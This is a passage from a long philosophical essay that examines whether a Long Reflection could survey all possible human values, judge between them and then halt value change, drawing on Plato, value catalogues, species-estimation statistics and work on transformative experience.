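# Fixing humanity's values after a Long Reflection: whether all possible values could be surveyed first, and whether change could then be stopped

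## The proposal and its five premises

The Long Reflection is a proposed period in humanity's future, lasting from a few centuries to a million years, in which people who no longer face serious danger of extinction work out what is worth valuing before they do anything irreversible. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord publicized the idea between 2018 and 2020. Their usual example of an irreversible act is settling space, because settlers would take their moral mistakes with them.

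How such a period should end is less settled. In one possible ending, people survey every value that anyone could hold, choose the best set, and then stop values from changing so that no later generation abandons what the inquiry found. The appeal is that an answer that took ten thousand years to reach would do little good if people gave it up over the next thousand. But surveying and choosing values would be very difficult philosophical work, and building institutions or machines that could keep those values fixed might be even harder.

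### Where the idea comes from

MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how people can do the most good), described the Long Reflection in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He began with Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but still defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes without noticing them. If that is right, moral knowledge is very valuable, and so is the freedom to act on it once people have it.

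His remedy is for humanity first to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin, to "basically zero", and to acquire far more intelligence and empirical knowledge. Humanity then holds off from settling the stars or building civilisation to any one plan while perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lends some support to this order with a proof that an agent unsure of its own values can do strictly worse by choosing at once than by refining those values first. The theorem leaves open whether the refining ever ends.

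In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, Ord makes the Long Reflection the second of three phases in humanity's future, after reaching existential security and before achieving our potential. Existential security is a condition in which total risk over all future time stays low, though never zero. Ord's arithmetic shows why security has to come first. At a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. MacAskill's inquiry would take that long, so the chance of finishing it would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, about 37 per cent. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent. A long inquiry therefore needs a risk that keeps falling or is already tiny.

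Estimates of the reflection's length vary by a factor of several thousand. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues in a 2019 research agenda, and thousands or millions from the writer Wei Dai. MacAskill's own figure went from 10,000 years to perhaps a million in the eight months between two interviews. He reasoned that if humanity may last for billions of years, even a million is a small part of the whole, like the time a sensible person spends thinking before choosing a career. This is an argument about how long humanity could wait without giving up much of its future, not an estimate of how long a survey of values would take, and the two lengths could be very different.

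Proponents expect daily life to continue during the reflection, and not everyone would have to take part. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spread over centuries and many fields. One reader feared that only a totalitarian world government could enforce such a pause. In the discussion below *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection of early sources, MichaelA (2020) replies that people would have to refrain only from acts that might be major and irreversible mistakes. This is a milder demand, but someone would still have to stop a determined group from launching its own ships, and MichaelA concedes that nobody has a detailed answer to how this would be done.

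Ord and MacAskill also want different things at the end of the Long Reflection, and neither asks for a general halt to changes in value. Ord comes closest, describing the ultimate aim as a "final answer" about the best kind of future and accepting that some later actions would fix large parts of humanity's course. But he thinks people can act before they complete the inquiry, as long as they have enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each irreversible step. He also proposes a guiding principle of minimising lock-in (an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely). MacAskill allows that some disagreements may never go away. In that case he imagines a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. He has also considered dividing the universe into ten billion shares and letting people trade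 them, though he worries that many owners would then miss the correct view, if there is one. The plan to find the best values and freeze them is closer to Ord's "final answer" than to these other ideas, but it goes well beyond what Ord wrote.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists a long reflection among the things to settle once the world has survived the arrival of advanced AI. MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, now treats the long reflection as one version of what he calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which humanity could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

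Critics have mostly attacked the beginning of the plan. The EA Forum entry reports an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that removing existential risk would already require the large, irreversible decisions that people were supposed to postpone. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that if careful and well-meaning thinkers end up in control of the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided, and that the futures to worry about are those without such a reflection. Both objections concern whether humanity would ever reach a Long Reflection, and the question of how it should end arises only if they can be answered.

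### Values, drift and two kinds of freeze

A value is whatever a person, group or institution treats as worth having or doing for its own sake. A man who visits his elderly father every Sunday because he cares about spending time with him is acting on a value. If he goes only to protect his inheritance, the visits have instrumental value for him, and he will stop once it is secure.

Cultural evolution is change in what a population believes, values and does that happens because people differ, learn from one another, and copy some traits more than others. Suppose a few people in an office answer messages on Sundays, and new arrivals copy them because they get promoted. After some years nearly everyone does it and considers it part of being conscientious, although nobody decided on this and quite possibly nobody wanted it.

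Value drift is a change in values that the earlier holders would not endorse even if they had all the later holders' information. Suppose a student joins a commercial law firm, planning to save money for two years and then work in legal aid, but at forty she no longer cares about legal aid. If her younger self would have been appalled even after hearing everything she had since learned, her values have drifted. But if she gave up the plan because she found that the legal aid office was harming its clients, and her younger self would have agreed after seeing the evidence, the change was an improvement by her original values and does not count as drift.

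The test is awkward to apply to whole societies, since the people who held the earlier values are dead and somebody has to guess what they would have said. It still matters, because a Long Reflection is supposed to change people's values by teaching them things, without letting those values drift over ten thousand years. The people who reach the verdict will be hundreds of generations removed from the people who posed the question.

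Someone who feared that values would drift might try a content freeze, which keeps particular values in force and blocks their revision, or a process freeze, which fixes only the procedure by which people may revise their values. For example, a school charter that requires the teaching of Latin and piety forever is a content freeze. Under a process freeze, the charter would let the governors teach whatever two thirds of them approve and forbid them only to change the two-thirds rule, so the school's curriculum could change completely over time.

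Ord's remarks on constitutions are closer to the second school. He suggests that humanity might protect its options with delays, large supermajorities, or commitments that are "merely very difficult to overturn", so that later generations could still correct errors. The two freezes can be hard to distinguish, because a procedure that requires enough agreement will in practice preserve whatever values were in force when it began.

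Neither freeze is the same as keeping a regime in power. Henry VIII stayed on his throne while England broke with Rome and changed its official faith. Values can also outlive the governments that promoted them. A ruler who wanted only to keep ruling might let subjects believe what they liked, or change the official creed whenever that was useful. The proposal to end the Long Reflection with a fixed set of values calls for a content freeze, and someone could accept it while caring very little who governs.

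### A precedent in Plato

The idea that a society could find the right forms and then keep them unchanged is old. In Plato's *Laws* (656d–657b, trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), an unnamed Athenian discussing the laws of a new colony in Crete admires Egypt's rule about music and art, though he adds that other things there are bad. He reports that the Egyptians long ago decided which postures and tunes were good, posted the list in their temples, and forbade painters and musicians to add anything new. He says that works made there 10,000 years earlier are "no whit better or worse" than those of his own day. The figure is legend, since Egypt had been a single kingdom for less than 3,000 years when Plato wrote.

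Still, the arts mattered to him. Plato has him describe education as training children to feel pleasure and pain in line with what the law defines as right, much of it through song and dance. Fixing the songs would therefore fix much of what the next generation cared about.

Yet in the same work the colony sends out observers, men over fifty with a good reputation, to look for wise people in other cities, whether or not those cities are well governed (951–952). Plato's Athenian holds that a state with no experience of good and bad men could never become perfect, and that its citizens would keep its laws from habit without understanding them. The observers are to confirm the sound laws and amend any deficient ones, and when they return they report to a council that meets every day before sunrise. An observer who comes back corrupted must live as a private person, and he faces death if a court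 convicts him of meddling with education and the laws.

A passage between these (772b–d) matches the modern proposal more closely. Plato gives the colony's rules for sacrifices and dances a ten-year trial, during which officials correct them from experience. The rules then become fixed, and changing them requires the consent of all the officials, the whole people and the oracles, so any objector can block a change.

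Scholars dispute how much the observers could alter. Jeremy Reid, in *Changing the Laws of the Laws* (2021), argues that they and the council fill gaps the lawgiver left and come to understand the laws better, but do not revise them. He acknowledges that the great majority of scholars disagree. Read most literally, the rule for change would give each of at least 10,080 citizens a veto. Reid thinks it more likely that the people vote as one body, but he considers the hurdle enormous even so. Either way, Plato's scheme amounts to a content freeze with a very narrow exception. The scheme also requires less of the search than the modern proposal does, because Plato's observers study customs that existing cities already follow, and his officials test their own rules in practice for a decade before the rules become permanent.

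### The five premises

The proposal to end a Long Reflection with a content freeze needs five claims to be true.

1. People can survey every candidate value.
2. They can judge the candidates well enough to compare them.
3. Reflection would single out a best set.
4. People could then halt value change.
5. Halting it would be better than letting it continue.

A candidate value is any value, or complete set of values, that the survey would have to consider, including those that nobody has yet held. Under premise 1, a survey is complete if it leaves out no candidate whose inclusion would change the final choice, so the surveyors may omit minor preferences such as a taste for green front doors. This allowance is sensible, but it makes premise 1 depend on premise 2. To know that an omission is harmless, the surveyors must be able to judge that the missing candidate, or at least the whole class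 it belongs to, would have lost. Premise 2 does not depend on premise 1, because people can compare three ways of life without having heard of a fourth.

Premise 3 depends on premises 1 and 2. If people cannot compare the candidates, no set of values can rank first. If they can compare them but the survey is incomplete, reflection yields the best of the values that someone happened to think of, and a later discovery could overturn the result. Even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, premise 3 may be false, because careful groups with the same list and evidence might rank the candidates differently, or two sets of values might each be better in its own way, with nothing to decide between them.

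Whether people could stop values from changing is largely independent of the earlier premises. It depends on how cultures change, what technology can do, and whether rivals would outcompete a society that stood still. Bad values might be as easy to hold in place as the best ones, so it would be especially dangerous if premise 4 were true and premise 3 false. If someone had been able to fix the values of Aristotle's Athens permanently, they would have preserved slavery, which Aristotle, one of the ablest moral thinkers of his age, endorsed. MacAskill's reason for wanting a Long Reflection is therefore also a reason for caution about ending it by fixing values.

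The usual argument for premise 5 relies on premise 3 and holds that once people have the best values, any change must be for the worse. This inference could fail, because a freeze might require so much surveillance and coercion that it did more harm than the drift it prevented, or because the freedom to go on changing might be among the things worth valuing. Someone could therefore accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. Conversely, a person who doubts that anyone will ever find the best values might still want to fix some decent ones, for fear of where undirected change would lead. This argument for fixing values as insurance needs its own evidence about how bad the alternative would be. If premise 4 is false, the practical question becomes whether an attempt that fails or only partly succeeds would be worth making.

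The proposal needs all five premises to be true, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole proposal about a one in three chance. The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the survey can never be complete but values can still be compared, people could adopt the best values they know and keep looking, perhaps under a process freeze that protected the search. If comparison fails, a longer survey would not help, because it would only add candidates that nobody can rank.

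## What a complete survey of values would have to cover

Whether people could survey all possible values depends on what "all possible values" means. It might mean the values people have held, those humans could conceive of, those any possible mind could hold, or only those worth considering. These sets differ enormously in size, so a survey could cover all of one and very little of another.

### Four readings of "all possible values"

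A survey of the values people have held would be a work of history and anthropology. Plato's observers, who travelled to see how other cities lived, did a small part of it. Only finitely many people have lived, so the set is finite, but to complete the survey researchers would need evidence about every society, including the people in each who kept their convictions to themselves. Writing is about five thousand years old and our species about three hundred thousand, so most of that evidence never existed in a lasting form. Even a perfect history would cover only the values people have held so far.

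The values humans could conceive include all of these and many more that nobody has held yet. In the year 1000 nobody could have cared about the privacy of their genetic data, because nobody had the idea of a gene. People can conceive of more values as they learn more, so a survey that was complete in one century might be incomplete in the next. To declare it finished, the surveyors would need reason to think that no later discovery would give people new things to care about. This would be especially hard to show during a Long Reflection, whose participants expect to learn a great deal. Some values may also make sense only to people who have lived by them.

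If the survey must cover any possible mind, human limits no longer restrict what it has to include. A mind might care only about how many lakes are perfectly round, or about the order in which the stars burn out. If minds can rank outcomes in any order, a complete survey has to cover every mathematically possible ranking. Some philosophers would shrink this set by excluding irrational patterns of concern. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought such a man irrational. But excluding every irrational pattern would require first specifying exactly which patterns are irrational.

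Under the proposal to end a Long Reflection with a freeze, surveyors would need to cover only the values that could change the final choice, which could be quite a small set. They could surely leave out a love of round lakes, for example. But they would need a rule for excluding values, and they would have to trust it before seeing everything it excludes. If surveyors in Aristotle's Athens had considered only the values that respectable citizens took seriously, they might never have considered equality between masters and slaves. A more cautious rule would admit more values, bringing the task closer to surveying every value humans could conceive.

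### How many rankings there are

The simplest way to make a survey of values complete is to list every possible set of values. Suppose a set of values only ranks outcomes from best to worst, without ties. Three outcomes have six possible rankings, because there are three choices for first place, two for second and one for last. In general, *n* outcomes have *n*! rankings (*n* factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*). Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 rankings, and 81 outcomes have about 5.8 × 10^120.

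The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, such as flipping one bit from 0 to 1, since it began. A physical system's energy limits how many of these operations it can perform per second, by a theorem of quantum mechanics. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter near enough to have affected us since the Big Bang, over the whole age of the universe. A computer made of all that matter, listing one ranking per operation, would still not have listed every ranking of 81 outcomes. It also could not store the list, because Lloyd estimates the available memory at about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

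Lloyd's figures are only good to within a factor of ten or so, but this hardly matters, because an 82nd outcome would multiply the number of rankings by 82. A Long Reflection of a million years would have only about a ten-thousandth of the time he allowed. On his deliberately generous estimate, all the computers built by 2001 had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations, enough to list the rankings of 29 outcomes but not of 30. Even 81 outcomes are not many, since seven yes-or-no questions about a future society, such as whether it has religion and whether people in it still die, already distinguish 128.

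Strict rankings are also only one kind of candidate. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) sort moral theories by how finely they compare options. Some theories leave certain pairs of options incomparable. Others only rank all the options. Others also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between options, and some of these set a true zero, so that one option can be twice as good as another. Three outcomes can be ordered in 6 ways without ties, 13 if ties are allowed, and 29 if some pairs may also be incomparable. If the relative sizes of the gaps matter, the number is infinite, because when A is best and C is worst, B could lie at any fraction of the distance between them.

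This rules out listing, but people can often find one item in a huge set without listing the rest. Anyone who can consistently say which of two outcomes is better can put 81 outcomes in order with at most 440 comparisons. They add outcomes to a list one at a time, comparing each with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until they find its place. This takes few comparisons because a good one eliminates about half of the remaining rankings. Surveyors could dismiss many candidates at once in the same way. For example, a sound argument that other people's pain is never good in itself would remove every ranking that treats it as good in itself.

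But whoever makes the comparisons must already have a standard for making them. Someone who knows what she values and only wants to spell it out can finish in an afternoon. A Long Reflection has to compare the standards themselves, and two people who apply different standards to the same 440 questions will produce different orderings. So the counting argument weakens premise 1 less than the size of 81! suggests, but the surveyors can answer it only by relying on premise 2, the claim that they can judge between values.

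### Letting one value stand for its neighbours

Another reply to the counting argument is that most of the rankings are nearly identical. Two sets of values that disagree only about the 79th and 80th places hardly need to be examined separately, so the surveyors could examine one representative from each group of similar rankings. Suppose that every candidate is a mixture of seven basic concerns, each weighted on a ten-step scale. There would then be 10^7 mixtures, and one person could look at them all in about 116 days at one per second. MacAskill's 10 billion people, working for 10,000 years and spending one person-day on each mixture, could cover 16 concerns. With 120 concerns there would be 10^120 mixtures, which is Lloyd's limit again.

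So the reply works only if the number of basic concerns is small and neighbouring mixtures are interchangeable. It is stronger on the second point than it may look. In a simple case, a civilisation can turn its resources into pleasure or beauty at the same constant rate, and the value of a future is the weighted sum of the two. Someone who weights pleasure and beauty 51 to 49 would produce only pleasure, and someone who weights them 49 to 51 would produce only beauty. But the second person would rate the future full of pleasure at 49/51, or 96 per cent, of the best one available. As long as values add up like this, getting the weights slightly wrong loses little value.

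Not all values add up like this. No point on the grid represents someone who believes that no amount of pleasure could justify torturing a child, because for any finite weight on torture, enough pleasure would outweigh it. Other values depend on combinations. A person might value loyalty in a good cause but think it worse than useless in a bad one, and a single weight for loyalty cannot express this.

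Leaving out a whole concern is the most serious mistake. If the surveyors had never thought about animal suffering, every mixture of values they considered would give it zero weight, and dividing the other weights into a hundred steps instead of ten would not correct this.

It may not be possible to list the concerns before weighting them. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options. The paper's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She rejects the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts her days from sunset. If she had asked "spicy or not spicy?" instead, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, although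 she would not mention them if asked what she cared about.

A survey that varied only the weights on a fixed list of outcomes would miss values like Masha's. It would also have to vary how outcomes are divided into groups, and just ten meals can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Aronowitz limits the argument to agents like us, who cannot consider every possibility in full detail. An ideal reasoner might not need such groups, but humans would do the survey, at least at first.

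### Existing catalogues

How many basic concerns people have is partly an empirical question, and researchers have published lists ranging from seven entries to several thousand.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He derived them from three needs that every human group has to meet, which are the biological needs of its members, coordination, and the survival of the group. He then looked for gaps with the help of researchers in 18 countries, who added items to his questionnaire that mattered in their own cultures and that they thought he might have missed. They assigned each new item in advance to one of the ten values. Answers to the new items correlated with answers to the other items under the same value, as expected, and no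 eleventh value appeared.

This is probably the best direct evidence that a short list can cover most of what living people care about, though Schwartz accepts that no test could settle the matter. In later studies that mixed locally gathered values with his items, the analysis sometimes produced an extra type of value, close to self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz and colleagues have since divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered all 19 from the answers of 9,590 Chinese participants. A questionnaire written to measure 19 values can show that people distinguish between them, but it is unlikely to reveal any others.

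Schwartz also found that, in samples from 67 countries, the ten values form a circle, with conflicting values such as stimulation and tradition on opposite sides. Patterns like this would shorten a survey of the values people have held, because some combinations hardly ever occur. They do not show that the rare combinations are bad.

Ten categories are also too coarse for a final choice. Universalism includes protecting the welfare of all people and of nature, so it covers both someone who wants to leave wild animals alone and someone who wants to redesign ecosystems so that no animal gets eaten. These two people would give opposite instructions to a civilisation about to carry life to other planets. Surveyors who examined only the first person's view and then marked universalism as covered would miss a candidate that could change the result.

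Another approach is to generate values from a theory, so that the catalogue includes some that nobody has held. In the theory of morality-as-cooperation, moral values are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Its proponents use game theory (the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another) to identify seven such values: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. They treat these as elements that combine into "molecules". For example, filial piety combines duty to family with deference to superiors, and the blood feud combines duty to family with the urge to repay injuries.

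The proponents suggested a molecule for each of the 21 possible pairs and found a real example of every one. Counting combinations of all sizes brings the total to 127, or 2,186 if the seven corresponding vices, such as betrayal and theft, are included. If it also matters which elements count for more within a combination, there are more than a million, and if the elements can come in any quantity, the number is unlimited.

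A complete survey would need something like this, since a set of rules can cover cases that nobody has met. But the result depends on having the right elements. If there were an eighth, there would be 255 combinations instead of 127, and a survey based on seven would miss more than half of them. The proponents expect that game theorists may find more elements. Finding examples for all 21 pairs is also not a severe test, because the same people chose the pairings and judged the fit. For instance, they analyse mercy as displaying one's power by being fair, but other readings seem just as natural. The theory also covers only cooperation. A castaway with nobody to cooperate with could still value music, knowledge or an untouched forest, and none of these is among the seven elements or follows from combining them.

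The longest catalogue is in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which a good answer required judgement as well as facts. They then had a version of Claude read each conversation and name, in one to four words each, the values that the chatbot expressed and those that the user stated. This produced 3,307 different labels for the chatbot's values and 2,483 for the users'. A clustering program sorted the chatbot's labels into 266 groups, then 26, then 5. Human reviewers who checked 80 other conversations agreed with the labels about 99 per cent of the time, although nobody measured how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

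Huang and colleagues found an equivalent in their list for every one of Schwartz's values. Their list has more than three thousand extra entries, but much of the extra length comes from finer labels, not from values Schwartz overlooked. The ten most common user values, for example, include both "clarity" and "clear communication". The researchers also counted any normative consideration that seemed to shape an answer, so the list includes means as well as ends. Efficiency is on it, though few people want efficiency for its own sake. And when a user asked for a prayer, "religious devotion" could be recorded as one of Claude's values, though the chatbot had only done what the user requested.

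In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* merged the list's 3,307 labels by hand into 339 and checked 309,815 newer conversations for each one, across three models and 20 languages. The Decoder dates the conversations to two weeks in May. The researchers then looked for a few dimensions that would summarise the results, such as one running from warmth to rigour, but the four main dimensions captured only 15 per cent of the variation.

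That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to cover the space of values with a handful of weights, though some of the other 85 per cent may be noise in the labelling. Recording only whether each of the 339 values is present or absent allows about 10^102 profiles. The study also found that Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers adjusted for what users were asking about. A survey in one language could therefore give a skewed picture of how common each value is.

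A team at Anthropic set the values on the original list against each other in pairs, of which there are almost 5.5 million, to see where twelve leading AI models disagree. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used one level of the list to classify the reasons that models gave when they argued about everyday moral dilemmas. All three projects began from values found in one week of conversations with one family of chatbots. They can show how those values vary and conflict, but they can't identify values that the original list left out.

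### Estimating what a survey has missed

Surveyors can learn something about the gaps in a catalogue of values from the catalogue itself. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species live in a forest from an incomplete count, relying mainly on the number of species they saw only once or twice.

Suppose the surveyors record 10,000 statements of value, and 50 of the values appear exactly once. A statement picked at random from the records would have a 50 in 10,000 chance of expressing a value found in no other statement. The chance that the next statement they collect will express an unrecorded value is therefore about the same, or 0.5 per cent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It gives the share of future statements that would express new values, but not the number of new values.

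The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator, known as Chao1, for the number of kinds a survey has missed. If *f*₁ kinds turned up once and *f*₂ turned up twice, the number missed is at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 50 values seen once and 25 seen twice, this gives 2,500/50, or at least 50 unseen values.

The Chao1 formula comes from the case where all the rare kinds are equally common. If there are *N* of them and each turns up λ times on average, about *N*e^−λ should go unseen by chance, *N*λe^−λ should be seen once and *N*λ²e^−λ/2 should be seen twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives exactly the number unseen. If some of the rare kinds are rarer than others, more go unseen than the formula gives, so Chao1 gives a minimum.

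In the example, at least 50 unseen values share 0.5 per cent of the probability, so on average each would come up no more than once in 10,000 statements. Even in the easiest case, with exactly 50 missing values that are all equally common, another 10,000 statements would reveal only about 32 of them. The surveyors would need about 40,000 additional statements in all before they could expect fewer than one value to be missing. Most of that work would go into finding the last few values, which may or may not be worth the delay.

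*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) used Chao1 to estimate how many medieval heroic and chivalric tales in six European languages have been lost, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. It counted 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 works surviving in a single manuscript and 143 in two. The formula implies that about 371 works are lost, so roughly 68 per cent of an estimated 1,170 survive. The estimated survival rate is 39 per cent for English works and 81 per cent for Irish ones.

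The same team estimated that about one manuscript in eleven has survived. Book historians working from medieval library catalogues had estimated about one in fourteen, and this rough agreement is some reason to trust the method. Applying Good–Turing to the same counts gives a chance of about 9 per cent (326/3,648) that the next manuscript found would contain an unknown work. Nearly a third of the works may be missing, but they make up a much smaller share of what anyone is likely to find, because most of them probably had few copies to begin with.

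These estimates cover only what the same kind of search could have found. Kestemont and colleagues leave out tales that people told aloud but never wrote down, and counting manuscripts can't show how many of those there were. A survey of living people has the same limit. If nearly every value in it turned up many times, both estimators would give a low number of missing values, even though the survey could not have found values that died with their holders or that nobody has thought of yet. Surveyors could add old texts, fiction and the inventions of philosophers, but each of these sources has limits too.

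Both formulas need counts of what appeared in only one or a few conversations, but Huang and colleagues deleted those items from the *Values in the Wild* records to protect users' privacy. The records would otherwise seem a good place to try the method, because three quarters of the chatbot's values occurred less than 0.04 per cent of the time.

Even where the counts exist, a small unseen share is reassuring only if rare values matter no more than common ones. In the *Politics*, Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust. A survey of Athenian opinion could have missed their view and still captured nearly everything citizens said they valued. In a study by Huang and colleagues, labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about one conversation in 10,000, but they helped the researchers find possible attempts to get around Claude's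 safeguards, which they passed on to Anthropic's safety teams. Counting how often values occur cannot rule out that an unseen value is better than all those on the list.

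## Whether a value can be judged before anyone has lived by it

Surveyors who dismiss a whole class of values by argument, or treat one value as representative of similar ones, assume that they can judge a value from a description of it. This assumption is part of premise 2 and may be false. A man without children can read many books about fatherhood and still not know how much he would care about his own child. If the same is true of a whole way of life, people may be unable to rank it without having lived it, and living it may bias them.

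### Paul's argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that the reader has a single chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all accepted and love it, but they say that no human could understand why.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, distinguishes two ways an experience can change people. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them something they could not learn in any other way, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their idea of who they are. A transformative experience does both. Her real-life examples include having a first child, joining the military and emigrating.

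1. To choose rationally between two lives, a person puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.
2. When the choice turns on what a life would be like for her, she finds its value by imagining herself living it.
3. She can imagine it accurately only if she has already had an experience of that kind.
4. A transformative experience is of a new kind, so she cannot find its value, and the calculation cannot start.
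5. The experience would also change what she cares about, so even if she could predict how she would value the new life, she would have to decide whether her present or her future preferences should count.

The last step holds even when a person can predict how she would later judge a new life. Suppose a woman without children rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and parenthood at 3, and good evidence shows that as a mother she would rate parenthood at 9. Neither rating of parenthood gives her a neutral basis for deciding. The 9 would come from a person she does not want to become, whose preferences came from being a mother, while the 3 comes from someone who does not know what being a mother is like.

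Paul limits the argument to choices about one's own life that depend on how it would feel, and sets morality aside. Bykvist (2015), in a review titled *Transformative Experience*, points out that someone can refuse to become a vampire because it would be wrong, without knowing what it is like. Much of what a Long Reflection has to settle is moral in the same way. Nobody needs to own a slave to judge slavery unjust. Bykvist also doubts that people need to know what an experience is like even when they care only about how it would go for them, because they may need to predict only whether they would like it. He thinks the real difficulty is that some choices change our deepest values. For a society choosing what to care about permanently, this is a more serious difficulty than not knowing what an experience is like.

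### When a whole society chooses

The political scientist Peter Allen applies Paul's idea to politics and suggests that Brexit may have been a collective transformative experience. British voters had little idea what leaving the European Union would involve until they went through it, and the process changed how the country saw its place in the world.

A choice of basic values could change people much more deeply. Suppose a society considers raising all its children in common, without parents. The adults who vote grew up in families and judge the plan by the attachments they formed there. If the plan is adopted, most adults sixty years later will have grown up without parents, and they may find families possessive and unfair. Their approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, because they might well have approved even if it had been a terrible mistake.

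Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, finds the same flaw in a test for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered would, on reflection, be glad of it afterwards. Nudging a contentedly childless man into adopting would pass, because he would come to love the child. Pettigrew thinks that asking him both before and after would not repair the test. Sometimes the two answers cannot be made to agree. In one of his earlier examples, a woman knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards beyond what the novel could meet, so she will regret her choice whether or not she writes it.

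### Testimony, imagination and second thoughts

One reply to Paul is that people can rely on others who have already made the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone enjoys looking into a mystery box, though nobody can say what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that a person who relies on such reports is not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like for her, and so is not choosing authentically. This answer is weaker when applied to a society, because we expect parliaments to consult evidence rather than imagine what their own futures would feel like.

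But looking into the box doesn't change people's standards. Converts who report that a new way of life is better may be judging it by standards they acquired along with it. They may also be unlike the people they advise. The encyclopedia illustrates this second problem with an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, a hypothetical survey in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who declined pain relief do. A woman who might decline pain relief cannot rely on the overall figure. Similarly, the first people to join a silent, propertyless community will mostly be people who suit it, so their contentment is weak evidence of how everyone else would fare.

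Another reply is that people can imagine more than Paul allows. Someone who has looked after a much younger brother, for example, knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that anyone who knows enough about parenthood in advance will not find it transformative. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024), a survey of the debate, reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about transformative events no worse than those about familiar ones. This weakens step 3 but not step 5, because a man could predict exactly how contented he would be in a new life and still be unsure whether that contentment was worth having. Computer simulations of whole societies might reveal more, but if the simulated people were detailed enough to report on a value, they would arguably have lived by it, and the surveyors would still be running an experiment.

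People also have preferences about their own preferences. A man who enjoys reality television may wish he enjoyed Handel instead, and he could let that wish decide. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives two reasons against this as a general solution. First, the higher preference often changes along with the lower one, so that a new parent both values parenthood and is glad to value it. Second, when the two conflict, rationality doesn't require the lower one to give way. The man could decide instead that his wish to like Handel was snobbery. Similarly, a society whose constitution praises simplicity while its citizens pursue luxury could give up either the ideal or the pursuit.

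Pettigrew also considers the view that values are opinions about what is objectively good, so that a change in values may be a discovery. He tests it on Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She expects to have strong views about soldiering by 30, and thinks she is as likely to admire it as to look down on it. One future Effie would rate an army career at 8.2 and the other at 1.8, so today she should rate it at 5, the average. This follows from the Reflection Principle, under which people's present opinions should match the average of the opinions they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

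The principle has exceptions, so surveyors cannot defer to every verdict they expect to reach. Someone who knows that a cult would leave her 99 per cent sure of its doctrines, for example, should not be 99 per cent sure of them now. Pettigrew eventually gives the principle up as too restrictive. Later opinions deserve deference only when people reach them by learning something, so the surveyors have to judge how values change as well as where they end up.

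Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. For a society, the weights would determine how much say to give people who tried a new way of life, people who didn't, and people not yet born. Choosing the weights requires choosing between values, so his method makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it.

Paul answers that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this, partly because it doesn't help someone choose between two new lives that both offer a discovery. Paul's answer does give a society a reason to try a new value, but no reason to make it permanent, since a society that adopts a value to find out what living by it is like should not fix that value before finding out.

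### Experiments in living

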